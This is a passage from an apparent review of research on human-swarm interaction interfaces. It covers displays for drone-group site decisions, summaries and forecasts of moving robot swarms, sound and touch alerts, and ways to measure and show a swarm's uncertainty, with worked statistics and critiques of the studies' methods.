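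Roundtree and colleagues also favour the abstract display because people with different abilities did about equally well with it. People with better spatial reasoning answered slightly more questions correctly with the individual display (r = 0.17), but there was no such correlation with the abstract display. However, when most people score around 90%, ability has little room to make a difference. Working memory was more strongly related to answers on projection (r = 0.45), but only the Oregon participants were tested for it, so the study can't show whether the abstract display reduces the need for a good memory. Among people who used the abstract display, those who spent more time on computers did somewhat better on comprehension.

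The advantage may also be limited to choosing among sites. In one earlier experiment with moving formations, abstract displays did worse than displays that showed every robot.

### Crossing the displays with two decision models

In a follow-up, Roundtree and colleagues examined whether combining the better display with the better decision model would produce the best system. Participants had also done the task with the simpler model described in the first section, which leaves the consensus to the operator. The researchers reanalysed data from the same 56 people, so their results extend the first study but do not replicate it.

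| Measure | Group can decide: individual | Group can decide: abstract | Operator must decide: individual | Operator must decide: abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all questions | 65.3% | 89.9% | 68.2% | 87.2% |
| Perception | 58.6% | 91.7% | 80.0% | 94.1% |
| Projection | 65.5% | 89.9% | 52.4% | 76.8% |
| Best site chosen | 75.0% | 88.4% | 75.3% | 92.9% |
| Mean value of the chosen site | 90.3 | 92.1 | 89.5 | 92.2 |
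| Minutes per decision | 4.3 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Mental demand | 19.3 | 23.6 | 18.3 | 16.5 |

No combination was best on every measure. With the abstract display, groups that could decide for themselves were fastest, while those that depended on the operator chose the best site most often. The individual display had some advantages in use. For example, operators gave fewer orders to move a group and kept windows open for less time when the group could decide for itself.

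Most of the trade-offs are between the two decision models rather than between the displays. With either model, people using the abstract display answered more questions correctly and chose the best site more often. With the operator-led model, they also chose significantly more valuable sites.

With the abstract display, mental demand fell from 23.6 to 16.5 when the operator had to build the consensus, even though this meant giving many more orders. An operator who has built up a group's support by hand presumably has a good idea of how much support each option has. When the group forms its own preference, the operator has to work it out from shaded quadrants and windows. The extra mental demand may therefore come from following the group's decision, which a better display could make easier.

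The projection scores show the same pattern. With both displays, people were better at predicting what would happen when the group could decide for itself. Roundtree and colleagues suggest that people expected the model to move towards the most valuable site and could base their predictions on that. They had no such guide when the outcome depended on the operator's own next orders. Everyone used the operator-led model last, so practice complicates all of these comparisons.

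### Progress bars and previews

The first study ended with suggestions for a better hub icon, such as writing "F8" on the hub of a group that favours site 8. Bhagat Smith, Baskaran and Adams built and tested a display along these lines in *Improving Transparency in Human-Collective Visualizations* (2024). Their display replaces the four quadrants with a progress bar and the number of the site that the group favours most. A yellow section shows the share of drones favouring that site and rises towards a dotted line at 50%, where drones start to commit in this version of the task. An orange section then shows how many have committed. The operator doesn't need to open a window to see which site is ahead and how close the group is to choosing it.

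The new display also previews the effect of an order. Bhagat Smith and colleagues made two versions. The Simple version shows a tick for a helpful order, a dash for a neutral one and a prohibition sign for a harmful one. The Informed version uses arrows and a shaded extension of the bar to show how much support would change. It also names the site that the group rates highest and uses a blue bar to show how likely the group is to choose it. Both versions put a large red X over abandoned sites.

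The Informed version calculates its previews from the current counts. If the operator asks a group to investigate a site, the preview adds 20 supporters to that site. If the operator abandons a site, the preview divides that site's supporters among the others in proportion to their existing support. Suppose 52 drones favour site 12, 18 favour site 9 and 14 favour site 3, and the operator considers abandoning site 3. Site 12 has 52 of the remaining 70 supporters, so the preview would give it 14 × 52/70, or about 10 drones, and site 9 the other four. The 14 drones would actually become uncommitted first, and might then support any site or none.

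Twenty-five people used both new versions in random order, so the comparison between the two versions is stronger than the earlier comparison between universities. The comparison with the old abstract display is weaker because Bhagat Smith and colleagues took that display's figures from the previous study.

| Measure | Simple | Informed | Old abstract display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best site chosen | 89.0% | 89.7% | 88.4% |
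| The same, hard decisions only | 81.0% | 87.5% | 81.4% |
| Mean value of the chosen site | 95.4 | 96.0 | 92.1 |
| Minutes per decision | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Best site's share of abandoned sites | 6.9% | 13.2% | 43.6% |
| Correct answers, all questions | 63.8% | 64.4% | 89.9% |

The redesign hardly changed how often groups chose the best site, but the task had become harder. In the earlier study, sites disappeared from the map once a group had moved to them, so some later decisions involved fewer options. In the new study, each group always had at least four sites to choose from. Similar accuracy on a harder task may be an improvement, but we can't tell how large it is without testing the old display on the new task.

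The questions have the same problem. The share of correct answers fell from about 90% to 64%, close to the score for the individual display in 2020. Bhagat Smith and colleagues attribute the drop to a harder task and harder questions. For example, they replaced a yes-or-no question about whether a group was likely to select a site with "Which Swarm can select the optimal site faster by investigating Site 16?" This explanation is plausible, but it means the questions provide no evidence that people understood the groups better with the new display.

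The main evidence that people understood the group better is the orders they gave. The best site made up only 7% to 13% of the sites they abandoned, and they almost never repeated an order. Both results are large improvements on the old display, and harder decisions would not explain them. But a person can follow a tick or obey a prohibition sign without knowing anything about the group. The Simple version, which gave less information about the effects of an order, led to fewer such mistakes than the Informed one, and the difference was significant for hard decisions. The previews probably prevented bad orders whether or not people understood why the orders were bad.

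People also relied less on the windows, though the drop was smaller than the raw counts suggest. Right-clicks on sites fell from 82 per participant to about 12, but the new figure appears to be an average per trial, while the old one covers at least two trials. With six to eight decisions per trial, the new figure works out at between 1.4 and 2.1 clicks per decision, compared with 3.1 before, according to the 2020 follow-up. Right-clicks on hubs did not clearly fall, averaging 28 for the Informed version and 38 for the Simple one, compared with 31 before. This is surprising because the hub icon was the part of the display that Bhagat Smith and colleagues had redesigned most thoroughly. Operators may still have wanted exact numbers, or information about the second- and third-place sites, which the bar leaves out.

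The extra information in the Informed version may be most useful when the choice is hard. Its users chose the best site in 87.5% of hard decisions, compared with 81.0% for users of the Simple version, but they did worse on easy ones (91.8% against 96.9%). Neither difference was significant, but on hard decisions the Informed users chose significantly more valuable sites, by about one point on average.

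Bhagat Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their previews may be inaccurate, because a group's behaviour depends partly on chance and the calculation uses only its current state. They did not report how often groups chose the site that the blue bar marked as likely, so an operator who sees the bar three-quarters full can't know whether to expect the group to choose that site three times in four.

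## Showing where a moving swarm is heading

The operator of a moving flock wants to know where it will be in half a minute, whether it is holding together and when to give the next order. Because the flock is not choosing between sites, the interface has no supporters to count and must derive this from the robots' positions and headings. It can show every robot's position and heading or reduce them to a few marks on a map.

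### From positions to a summary

The simplest summary is the centroid, the robots' average position. For N robots at positions p₁ to p_N, it is

c = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

An ellipse around the centroid adds the swarm's extent. One way to compute it uses the covariance matrix, which records how widely the positions vary along each axis of the map and how the two coordinates vary together:

S = [(p₁ − c)(p₁ − c)ᵀ + … + (p_N − c)(p_N − c)ᵀ] / N

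The ellipse consists of all points p for which

(p − c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (p − c) = k²

The ellipse's long axis points in the direction in which the swarm is most spread out. The eigenvalues of S, λ₁ and λ₂, are the variances along its two axes, so the ellipse reaches k√λ₁ and k√λ₂ from the centroid, where k is a scale factor the designer chooses. At k = 2, the ellipse encloses about 86% of a swarm whose positions follow a normal distribution.

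Many swarms do not form a single compact group. Suppose 100 robots cluster around one point and another 100 around a point 40 metres to the east, with a standard deviation of two metres in each cluster. The centroid lies on empty ground between them, and with k = 2 the ellipse is about 80 metres long and eight wide. An unbroken column of robots 70 metres long would produce the same ellipse, so the operator could not tell from the ellipse that the swarm had split.

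The centroid also hides stragglers. In the second section's example, one robot of 200 has strayed to 50 metres, but the average moves only from 5 to 5.2 metres, and the covariance ellipse ends at about 14. An ellipse enclosing every robot would be mostly empty.

An interface can summarize a swarm's headings by representing each one as an arrow of length one and averaging the arrows. The average arrow points in the group's direction of travel, and its length, from 0 to 1, shows how closely the robots' headings agree. But the length is 0 both when the two halves of a swarm head in opposite directions and when the robots circle in a ring.

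A density heat map divides the area into cells and colours each one by how many robots are in it. It reveals a split in the swarm if the cells are smaller than the gap between the groups, but it doesn't show which way the robots are heading. The interface can also show only a few of the real robots, either those at the edge or the spread-out leaders described earlier.

### Predicting where the swarm will end up

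*The Effect of Display Type on Operator Prediction of Future Swarm States* (Walker, Lewis and Sycara, 2016) tested how well people could predict a swarm's future with each of four displays. Twenty-six people watched 256 simulated robots gather, disperse or flock for 30 seconds. On a touch screen, they drew the area they expected the swarm to cover at the end, and could redraw it as often as they liked.

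One display showed every robot. Another showed a centre mark, an ellipse around the whole swarm and a smaller ellipse around its middle half. A third showed only the robots at the edge, and a fourth showed only leaders spread through the group. According to Walker's thesis, the full display needs three numbers per robot, or 768 per update, while the centre and ellipses need 34 and the edge robots need at most 16.

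The score was the area shared by the drawing and the final swarm, divided by the area covered by either. The centre and ellipses scored 51.2% and the full display 50.5%, which was not a significant difference. Both scored significantly higher than the spread-out leaders (46.9%) and the edge robots (45.5%).

All four scores look low, partly because the same drawing error lowers the score more when the swarm is small. Drawing the outline one metre too wide all round gives a score of 83% for a swarm that fills a circle ten metres in radius, but 56% if the radius is three metres. This may be why people scored higher for dispersing swarms (65.8%) than for gathering ones (43.1%) or flocks (40.0%).

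Early predictions are the most useful to operators. In the first 15 seconds of a trial, the overall differences between displays were not significant. The best display also depended on the swarm's behaviour. The display of the centre and ellipses did better than the spread-out leaders for a gathering swarm (37.5% against 31.7%), while the full display did better than both leader displays for a dispersing one. For flocks, early predictions scored only 25.4% on average. Walker had expected leaders to help most with flocks, since the ellipses don't show headings, but reported no such advantage.

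This analysis has the same weakness as that of the drone decisions, since it treats about 1,650 drawings by 26 people as independent. The lack of a significant difference between the full display and the ellipses also does not prove that they are equally good. However, an earlier search task supports the result. *Human Influence of Robotic Swarms with Bandwidth and Localization Issues* (Nunnally, Walker and colleagues, 2012) found that operators performed well both with a summary of the swarm's centre and spread and with a live view of every robot.

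### When the task needs more than an outline

Walker then had 21 people use the same four displays to steer a flock of 256 robots past obstacles to a goal 80 metres away. The simulation paused three times in each trial, and participants drew the swarm's outline and its average heading.

The ellipses again matched the full display for drawing the outline. The full display was significantly better than all the others for judging the heading, where the spread-out leaders were no better than the ellipses and the edge robots were worst. Participants took significantly longer to reach the goal with the edge robots, but their times with the other three displays did not differ significantly. The spread-out leaders were therefore good enough for steering, although they had been poor for prediction. A person guiding a flock to a region needs its rough position and shape more than its exact boundary.

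Participants ranked the spread-out leaders below the edge robots, even though they were slowest with the edge robots. Trials tended to be faster when participants estimated the swarm's outline and heading more accurately, but accuracy on each explained only about 5% of the variation in time. An operator who can see the results of a command can correct course without a precise estimate of the swarm's state.

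In another experiment, which compared five visualisations, people identified a swarm's task more easily when they saw the individual robots. Participants in the prediction study had to answer a different question, which may be why the results seem to conflict. Predicting an outline mostly requires knowing the present outline and how it is changing, and an ellipse shows both. Recognising a task can depend on how the robots move relative to one another. For example, robots circling in a ring and robots hovering in place can have the same ellipse, but they look different when shown individually. The experiments also used different displays, which may explain part of the difference in results.

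### Forecasts for delayed messages

A display can do some of the predicting for the operator. In the foraging experiment from the second section, where messages took ten seconds each way, Walker and colleagues also tested a screen that drew a pale shadow ahead of each robot. The screen showed each robot where it had been ten seconds earlier, and the shadow showed where it would be 20 seconds after that if it kept its heading and its speed of half a metre per second. The shadow was therefore a prediction for ten seconds from the present, when a command sent now would arrive.

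If an earlier command was still on its way, the forecast stopped at the moment the robots would receive it. For example, three seconds after sending a command, the operator saw a forecast that extended only 17 seconds beyond the old picture.

| Condition | Targets found (of 40) | Coverage of target-rich regions (m² per second) |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 19.9 | 1.47 |
| Delay | 16.7 | 0.98 |
| Delay with forecast | 18.9 | 1.24 |

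The forecast recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and half the lost coverage. Walker and colleagues conclude that it removed the delay's harm, because neither result differed significantly from the no-delay condition. With 21 participants, though, they could easily have missed a smaller remaining loss.

The forecast was also crude because it moved each robot in a straight line, although the robots were adjusting their headings to match their neighbours'. A robot that was 30 degrees off course and corrected itself at once would end up about five metres from its shadow, beyond its four-metre sensing range. These errors would be largest just after a change of heading, when the robots were least aligned. Walker's thesis suggests including the robots' interactions in the forecast, or replacing the 40 shadows with a predicted centre and ellipse.

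A forecast can also cover the mission rather than the robots' positions. In *The Effect of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime on Performance*, Abioye, Hunt and colleagues (2024) gave operators estimates of how long tasks would take with the number of drones they had deployed. Operators could add or withdraw drones, which changed the cost of the mission. The estimates improved mission performance without significantly affecting workload.

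### Choosing the moment for a command

Some swarms should be left alone for a while before being given a command, and people can learn roughly how long to wait. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*. Participants watched a swarm move from random positions towards one formation and decided when to send it to another. One display showed only the robots' positions, and the other added their velocities and headings.

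Nagavalli and colleagues conclude that it helps to show "consensus variables", the quantities the robots are trying to agree on. An observer who sees only the robots' positions can infer these quantities only slowly.

Velocity arrows could help in the second section's worked example, where two swarms looked identical at first but only one should have been left to wait. The arrows would differ from the start, because the swarm that should wait moves sideways at 1.6 units per second and upwards at 8, while the other moves sideways at 16 and upwards at 0.8. The operator would still have to learn what the arrows mean for timing.

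People can learn some of this from experience. In another experiment that Walker reviews, participants told a scattered swarm either to gather or to spread out, aiming to cover as much ground as possible among obstacles. They chose correctly about 60% of the time at first and about 80% by the end of 50 trials. However, they did not have to decide when to give the command.

### Heat maps and individual drones

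Divband Soorati, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Designing a User-Centered Interaction Interface for Human–Swarm Teaming*, asked 100 people to compare a heat map with a display of individual drones. Each person watched a 35-second video of 50 drones as black dots, then one of a heat map. They rated both displays and chose which they would prefer in seven situations:

| Situation | Individual drones | Heat map | Significant preference |
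|---|---|---|---|
| Larger swarm | 21 | 79 | Yes |
| Time is critical | 28 | 72 | Yes |
| Showing motion and coverage | 31 | 69 | Yes |
| Limited communication | 43 | 57 | No |
| Time is not critical | 43 | 57 | No |
| Transparency | 44 | 56 | No |
| Detecting errors | 74 | 26 | Yes |

The heat map also received higher average ratings for usability (36.8 against 31.9) and acceptance (34.6 against 29.7). But everyone saw the dots first, so the order may have influenced the ratings. More importantly, the participants only watched and did not have to find a faulty drone or predict where the swarm would go. Walker's steering experiment shows that people can dislike a display that helps them.

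The preference for individual drones when looking for errors still makes sense, because the heat map's colour doesn't change if one of five drones in a cell stops working but stays in the air. Divband Soorati and colleagues suggest keeping the heat map as the main display and adding individual drones as a diagnostic tool.

They later built an interface with two heat maps, each a grid of 40 by 40 cells. The belief map shows what the drones have found, and the confidence map shows how far to trust that information. Confidence in a cell rises when a drone visits and fades afterwards. Drones exchange maps when they meet, and the operator receives maps only from drones nearby. The operator can also steer the drones by editing the confidence map, since they move towards areas of low confidence and away from areas of high confidence. A bright, high-confidence patch may therefore have no drones in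 it, either because they left some time ago or because the operator brightened it to keep them away.

### A tablet interface that shows every robot

With a small swarm, the interface can show every robot. In *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots find a target. Active robots were dark blue, disabled ones light blue and trapped ones yellow. The tablet alerted participants to hazards that the robots had no information about, and participants tapped cells on the map to make the robots avoid those cells. They could also swipe to push nearby robots in one direction.

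More than half the robots reached the target in nearly 67% of tasks, and more than half stayed active in nearly 94%. The researchers tested no alternative display, so these figures don't measure how much the colours or the individual robots helped.

A companion paper, *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025), compares task performance with answers to questions about the situation. Twice during each five-minute task, the screen went blank and participants answered 14 questions. Participants who scored higher on perception and projection tended to bring the active robots' centroid closer to the target (the scores' correlations with distance were −0.64 and −0.60). The correlation for comprehension was weaker, at −0.32.

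The figures come from participants' second attempt at the tasks, which Wattearachchi and colleagues chose partly because it produced more significant correlations. That choice probably makes the relationship look stronger than it is. The performance measure also relies on the swarm's centroid, so ten robots 20 metres west of the target and ten 20 metres east would get a perfect score even though none had found it.

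Practice had mixed effects. When hazards were scattered over the map, the median distance of the swarm's centroid from the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres between attempts. When the hazards moved, it rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres, so the paper's conclusion that people learned to use the interface holds for only some conditions.

### Sound and touch

An operator with other work to do may miss a change on the screen. In *Extreme Scalability*, Haas, Fields and colleagues (2009) tested sound and touch with 16 Marines to address this. The Marines monitored 40 simulated aircraft accompanying a convoy of four trucks while doing a second task with a cursor on another display. Coloured lights showed the swarm's speed, strength, capability and dispersion, and text boxes gave updates on the swarm and the convoy.

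When something changed, the Marines had to press a button for the type of signal and name it aloud. In some conditions, a recorded voice in their headphones, a vibrating belt, or both also alerted them to the change. The direction of the sound or vibration indicated the type of signal.

| Display | Response time (seconds) | Workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| Visual only | 2.84 | 27.4 |
| Visual and sound | 1.55 | 9.6 |
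| Visual and touch | 1.71 | 10.9 |
| Visual, sound and touch | 1.38 | 11.4 |

Each added cue made responses significantly faster and reduced workload, but the three combinations did not differ significantly from one another. A belt could therefore be enough when operators need to keep their ears free. The cues helped the Marines notice changes sooner but could hardly have improved recognition, because the Marines identified 99.9% of all signals correctly. The interface also handled the harder task of turning the motion of 40 aircraft into messages such as "Dispersion Yellow", and the Marines did not have to predict what the swarm would do next or correct its behavior.

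Touch can also help with steering. *Using Haptic Feedback in Human-Swarm Interaction* reports two studies in which a haptic device, which pushes back against the hand, gave operators feedback about obstacles near the swarm. The feedback improved performance, and operators did best when they could both see and feel the forces from the obstacles.

### Choosing a level of detail

The level of detail should depend more on the operator's next decision than on the size of the swarm. An outline is enough to judge whether a flock will fit through a gap, and Walker's ellipses provide one with less than a twentieth of the full display's data. To judge whether the robots have agreed on a direction, the operator needs their headings or a good summary of them. To find a faulty robot, the operator needs to see individual robots or have an alarm that identifies it.

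An operator who can switch between these views may still not know when to, because a summary can hide the reason for switching. The interface could check for this by, for example, working out which robots are in contact, directly or through others, and drawing a separate ellipse around each connected group. The two clusters in the earlier example would then appear as two small ellipses, and the straggler on its own.

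Walker tested a related idea with 22 people who guided 32 robots in search of hidden targets. One group also saw lines between robots in contact and a graph of the swarm's area and recent finds. This group did not find significantly more targets than the others, though a study of this size could detect only a large benefit. Participants who saw the lines also had to notice for themselves when the swarm split, whereas separate ellipses or an alarm would mark the split for them.

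The forecast should start from the individual robots, whatever the screen shows. If a swarm splits into two equal clusters that move apart at the same speed, its centroid stays still, and a forecast based on the centroid would show the swarm as stationary.

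## Measuring and displaying a swarm's uncertainty

A count of supporters or a forecast path looks exact on a screen even when the swarm's state is in doubt. A designer can add a confidence figure, but "75% confident" could reflect at least four sources of uncertainty: the robots' sensors may be noisy, the robots may disagree with one another, many of them may not have reported lately, or the outcome may depend on events that haven't happened yet. The operator should respond differently to each, so a single figure that combines them is of little use.

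| Source of uncertainty | Suitable measure | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Standard error of the combined estimate | Take more readings, preferably with other sensors |
| Disagreement | Entropy of the commitments, or spread of the headings | Wait, or back one option |
| Missing or old reports | Interval for the whole group, and age of the reports | Collect more reports |
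| Future events | Share of simulated futures that end in each outcome | Prepare for several outcomes |

Measurement error is the easiest source of uncertainty to calculate. Suppose each robot's estimate of a site's value has a standard deviation of ten points. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a standard error of 10/√n, or about 1.3 points for 60 robots.

### Disagreement among members

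Entropy measures how evenly a group is divided. If p₁ to pₖ are the shares of robots in each of k camps, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ)

Entropy is zero when every robot is in the same camp and reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when all k camps are the same size. The drone group from the first section, with 130 drones uncommitted, 52 for site 12 and 18 for site 9, has an entropy of 1.22 bits out of a possible 1.58.

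Entropy depends on how drones are divided among camps, regardless of which camp is which. A group with 130 drones for site 12, 52 uncommitted and 18 for site 9 would also score 1.22 bits, although it has more than twice the support it needs for a quorum. An interface can avoid this confusion by showing the uncommitted share separately and calculating entropy only for drones with a preference. For the original group, that entropy is 0.82 bits out of a possible 1.

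For a moving swarm, the spread of the robots' headings measures uncertainty about direction. In *Robotic Swarm Connectivity with Human Operation and Bandwidth Limitations*, Nunnally, Walker and colleagues had 25 people guide 30 simulated robots towards hidden targets. One display showed an ellipse for the robots' positions and the standard deviation of their headings, so operators could tell whether the robots had agreed on a direction. Operators did as well with this display as with a live view of every robot, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the standard deviation from that of the ellipse.

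### Missing and outdated reports

Suppose 40 of 200 robots have reported and 14 of them favour a site. The estimated support is 35%, which is above the 30% quorum. If the 40 are a random sample, the standard error is

SE = √[p(1 − p)/m × (N − m)/(N − 1)]

where p is the share among the robots that reported, m is the number of reports and N is the size of the group. The second factor shrinks the error to zero as the last robots report. Here the standard error is 6.8 percentage points, and a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors either way, runs from about 22% to 48%.

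The group may therefore have a quorum, but the reports don't prove it. If every total from 0 to 200 supporters was equally likely before any reports arrived, the chance that at least 60 robots favour the site is about 80%. If 35% of reports were still in favour, the interface would need about 128 of them for the whole interval to lie above 30%.

All of this depends on the 40 reporting robots being a random sample. If they are not, support could be anywhere from 7% to 87%, because the 160 robots that did not report could all reject the site or all favour it.

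Robots near the hub are often a poor sample of the swarm. If robots can report only at short range, those that favour a nearby site return more often, so the interface receives more reports from them. Suppose 35% of the site's supporters are in range at any moment, compared with about 16% of the other robots. A group with 40 supporters would then produce the reports in the example, 14 in favour and 26 not. Its true support is 20%, which is outside the interval and well short of a quorum. Collecting more reports at the hub would narrow the interval without correcting this bias.

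Nunnally and colleagues' low-bandwidth condition had a similar bias. Only the robot holding a token could report, and it then passed the token to a random neighbour. Robots with more neighbours received the token more often, and any that had lost contact with the group never received it. The screen showed the last 21 reports, some of which could come from the same robot. Even if each report had come from a robot chosen at random from all 30, the 21 reports would have covered only about 15 robots on average.

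Participants gave fewer commands in this condition, probably because they had to wait for enough reports to judge the swarm's state. The swarm was also less well connected. An interface could partly correct the bias by giving less weight to robots that report often, but weighting cannot replace the missing data from robots that never report.

Reports also lose value with age. If robots change their preference at random, once every five minutes on average, only 37% will have kept the same preference five minutes after reporting it. In general, the share is e^(−a/T), where a is the report's age and T is the average time between changes. A display could fade each report at this rate, but robots may change their preferences more often when the group is close to a decision.

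*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021) measures information loss as the time between two updates of an operator's screen. Operators in different places can have different delays, so two people may disagree because their screens show the swarm at different moments. This measure can miss old data, because a screen that refreshes every second may still show a position from a minute ago. The interface should therefore calculate each position's age from the time stamp on its report.

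The confidence map by Divband Soorati and colleagues shows how recent information is by fading where drones have not been lately. It does not show how accurate the information was, because a single visit gives a map cell full confidence, however noisy the drone's sensor. Confidence was always high around the operator because the drones in radio range had just flown there.

The rate of fading also has to suit the environment. The paper gives a decay factor of 0.0001 per simulation step. If that is the share of confidence lost at each step, a cell would lose only 2% in 200 steps. In one simulation the disaster moved in that time, so the map could have shown the old position as nearly certain until a drone returned.

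### Shared errors and recruited agreement

Averaging removes errors that differ from robot to robot. It does not remove errors that the robots share, such as those caused by glare at a site or a badly calibrated batch of sensors. Suppose n estimates are equally noisy, each with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The variance of the average is then

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

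An average of n_eff independent estimates would have a variance of σ²/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of estimates:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With 60 estimates and r = 0.1, the effective number is 60/6.9, or about 9, which raises the standard error of the site's value from 1.3 points to 3.4. Adding robots hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, and even a thousand robots would bring it only to 9.9.

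An error that shifts every robot's estimate by the same amount doesn't change the gaps between the estimates, so the robots' disagreement cannot reveal it. In the floor-sensing simulations by Chin and colleagues, each robot corrected its readings for the known accuracy of its sensor. Suppose the assumed accuracy is 80% but the true accuracy is 70%. On a floor that is 60% black, the robots would detect black in 54% of readings and correct this to about 57%. With enough readings, they would all agree on this wrong answer with high confidence. To estimate r, an engineer needs past cases in which the truth is known.

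Recruitment makes agreement even weaker evidence. Suppose two sites are equally good and 100 robots favour each. Pairs of robots meet at random, and one copies the other's preference. The swarm will eventually become unanimous, with each site equally likely to win, so unanimity carries no information about which site is better.

Real colonies do better than this because their members recruit more strongly for better sites and may inspect a site themselves after being recruited. But they can still agree on a poor site. In the drone task by Roundtree and colleagues, simulated groups without an operator chose the best site about 74% of the time. The groups that chose worse sites also built up enough support to move, so an operator who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would trust them too much.

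A better display would show how many robots assessed a site before another robot recruited them. If two sites each have 60 supporters, the one that 20 robots found independently has more evidence behind it than the one that four found independently. Later inspections also add some evidence, provided the robots measure the site afresh instead of copying the recruiter's estimate.

### Doubt about what happens next

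Even if an interface had complete and accurate information about the swarm's present state, some outcomes would still depend on chance, such as which robots meet at the hub. The interface can estimate the probability of each outcome by copying the swarm's state into a simulator and running the simulation forward many times. If 700 of 1,000 runs end at site 12, the estimated probability is 70%, with a margin of error of about three percentage points.

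That margin accounts only for the limited number of runs, not for errors in the simulator or gaps in the reports. The interface can account for the gaps by starting the runs from different states that fit the reports. In the earlier example, one run might start with 50 supporters and another with 90.

*A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (Abioye, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tested a forecast of this kind with 180 people, extending the 2024 study described in the previous section. Participants had six minutes and £2,000 to complete 40 deliveries with three to ten simulated drones. The software ran repeated simulations to estimate the probability of finishing by any given time.

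Abioye and colleagues thought this probability might be hard to interpret, so the screen instead showed an "estimated completion time", the time by which the probability of finishing reached 99%. A participant who mistook this for the most likely time would have thought the mission was running later than it was, and might have added drones it didn't need.

Another version of the screen showed random forecasts, each 200 to 400 seconds ahead, regardless of how many drones were flying. Each experiment compared two conditions, and its 60 participants tried both:

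| Experiment | Condition | Finished in time | Finished in time, within 10% of budget | Cost per delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No forecast | 29 | 19 | £52.85 |
| 1 | Model forecast | 46 | 35 | £52.83 |
| 2A | No forecast | 25 | 19 | £51.46 |
| 2A | Random forecast | 46 | 25 | £54.40 |
| 2B | Model forecast | 46 | 30 | £53.51 |
| 2B | Random forecast | 49 | 26 | £55.47 |

Random forecasts helped about as many people finish on time as accurate ones did, but at a significantly higher cost. Abioye and colleagues suggest that the task may have been simple enough for any hint about the finishing time to help. Another possible explanation is that, after 160 seconds, even the shortest random forecast put the finish at or beyond the six-minute limit, which gave people a continuing reason to add drones. That would help when most people would otherwise finish late, even though the forecasts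 contained no information about the swarm.

The experiments also show that designers can't validate an uncertainty display by performance alone, because the random forecast would have looked successful if judged only by the finishing rate. Abioye and colleagues propose adding a confidence rating to the estimated time but have not tested one.

### How people read intervals, dots and paths

Most experiments on uncertainty graphics concern weather or other forecasts, not swarms. In *Decisions in the Balance* (2026), Matzen, Stites and colleagues compared 15 graphics and five text formats. Participants read wind forecasts and decided whether to cut power to a circuit to prevent a wildfire. Different graphics of the same forecasts produced very different decisions. Participants relied mainly on how wide the uncertainty looked and whether any part of it crossed the danger threshold. Professional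 grid operators were more cautious overall, but the same visual cues influenced them too.

A quorum is also a threshold, so the choice of interval could sway a swarm's operator in the same way. In the example with 40 reports, the 95% interval (22% to 48%) crosses the 30% threshold, but the 50% interval (30.4% to 39.6%) does not. An operator might hold back after seeing the wide bar and go ahead after seeing the narrow one, although the evidence is the same. The interface should label the interval and also show the probability relevant to the decision, here the 80% chance of a quorum.

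A quantile dotplot can show that chance without a number. It represents the possible values with, for example, 20 dots, each standing for a one-in-20 chance. For the same 40 reports, about 16 dots would lie above the quorum line and four below it. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) lists dotplots among the effective ways to show uncertainty about a single quantity.

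Hypothetical outcome plots show uncertainty by animating one possible outcome after another. Hullman, Resnick and Adar found in an experiment that these plots worked better than error bars and violin plots for judging how reliably one quantity exceeds another. An operator has to make the same kind of judgement when two sites have similar support.

Sample paths are useful when a moving swarm has distinct possible futures. If half the simulated runs pass north of a building and half pass south, the average path goes through the building, where no swarm will fly. Drawing ten of the simulated paths would show both routes, but Fygenson and colleagues point out that people then have to work out the most likely outcome themselves. People also trust summaries more than charts with several forecasts.

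### Shading, blur and confidence labels

Designers often use faded or blurred marks for doubtful information. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes an experiment in which people judged whether an object was friendly or hostile. They did better with icons degraded to reflect the uncertainty than with displays that added probabilities. The paper also describes research suggesting that people sort uncertainty into a few categories instead of reading it as a continuous scale. A display with many shades may therefore convey no more than one with three or four.

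People are especially poor at judging extreme probabilities. A rise from 50% to 55% changes the odds from 1:1 to about 1.2:1, while a rise from 95% to 99% changes them from 19:1 to 99:1. A shaded scale would make the second change look slightly smaller than the first. For a rare but serious failure, "one mission in 100" is probably clearer than a slightly paler icon.

Fygenson and colleagues tested how people combine an interval with a separate rating of how far to trust the forecast. In each of three experiments, about 300 participants did a version of the power-cut task, with payments that made it worth cutting the power when the chance of dangerous wind exceeded 35%. Each chart showed a 50% interval, and most also showed a rating of the forecaster's confidence.

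In the first experiment, the words "low confidence" made people more likely to cut the power when the risk was 25% and less likely at 50% or 75%. "High confidence" made little difference at most risk levels. The low rating therefore made people less decisive on both sides of the threshold.

Both changes worked against the participants. Their pay depended on outcomes that followed the percentages in the charts regardless of the rating, so they would have earned more on average by ignoring the rating. With a real swarm, a low rating should normally carry information, but the operator still needs to know what it changes. If old reports could shift the estimate by ten points, the interface can widen the interval by that amount. A separate label is better kept for doubts nobody can quantify, such as whether the simulator suits the terrain.

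The second experiment added icons to the words, and the third dropped the words and changed the look of the interval. Coloured icons, blurred icons, coloured intervals and semi-transparent intervals all affected decisions much as text alone did. Transparent icons and a blurred edge around the interval had larger effects below the threshold and smaller ones above it. The blurred edge was a compromise, because blurring the interval itself would have made it look wider. People also strongly associated red, yellow and green with danger, so a swarm's operator might think a red site is hazardous when the only problem is that few robots have visited it. The "medium" and "high" ratings did not differ consistently in their effects.

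Using separate marks for different sources of uncertainty can help users. Cha and colleagues describe an air-traffic display that drew red circles for uncertain positions and varied the thickness of a yellow line for uncertain sensor values. People who saw these marks needed significantly fewer attempts to identify a target than people who did not.

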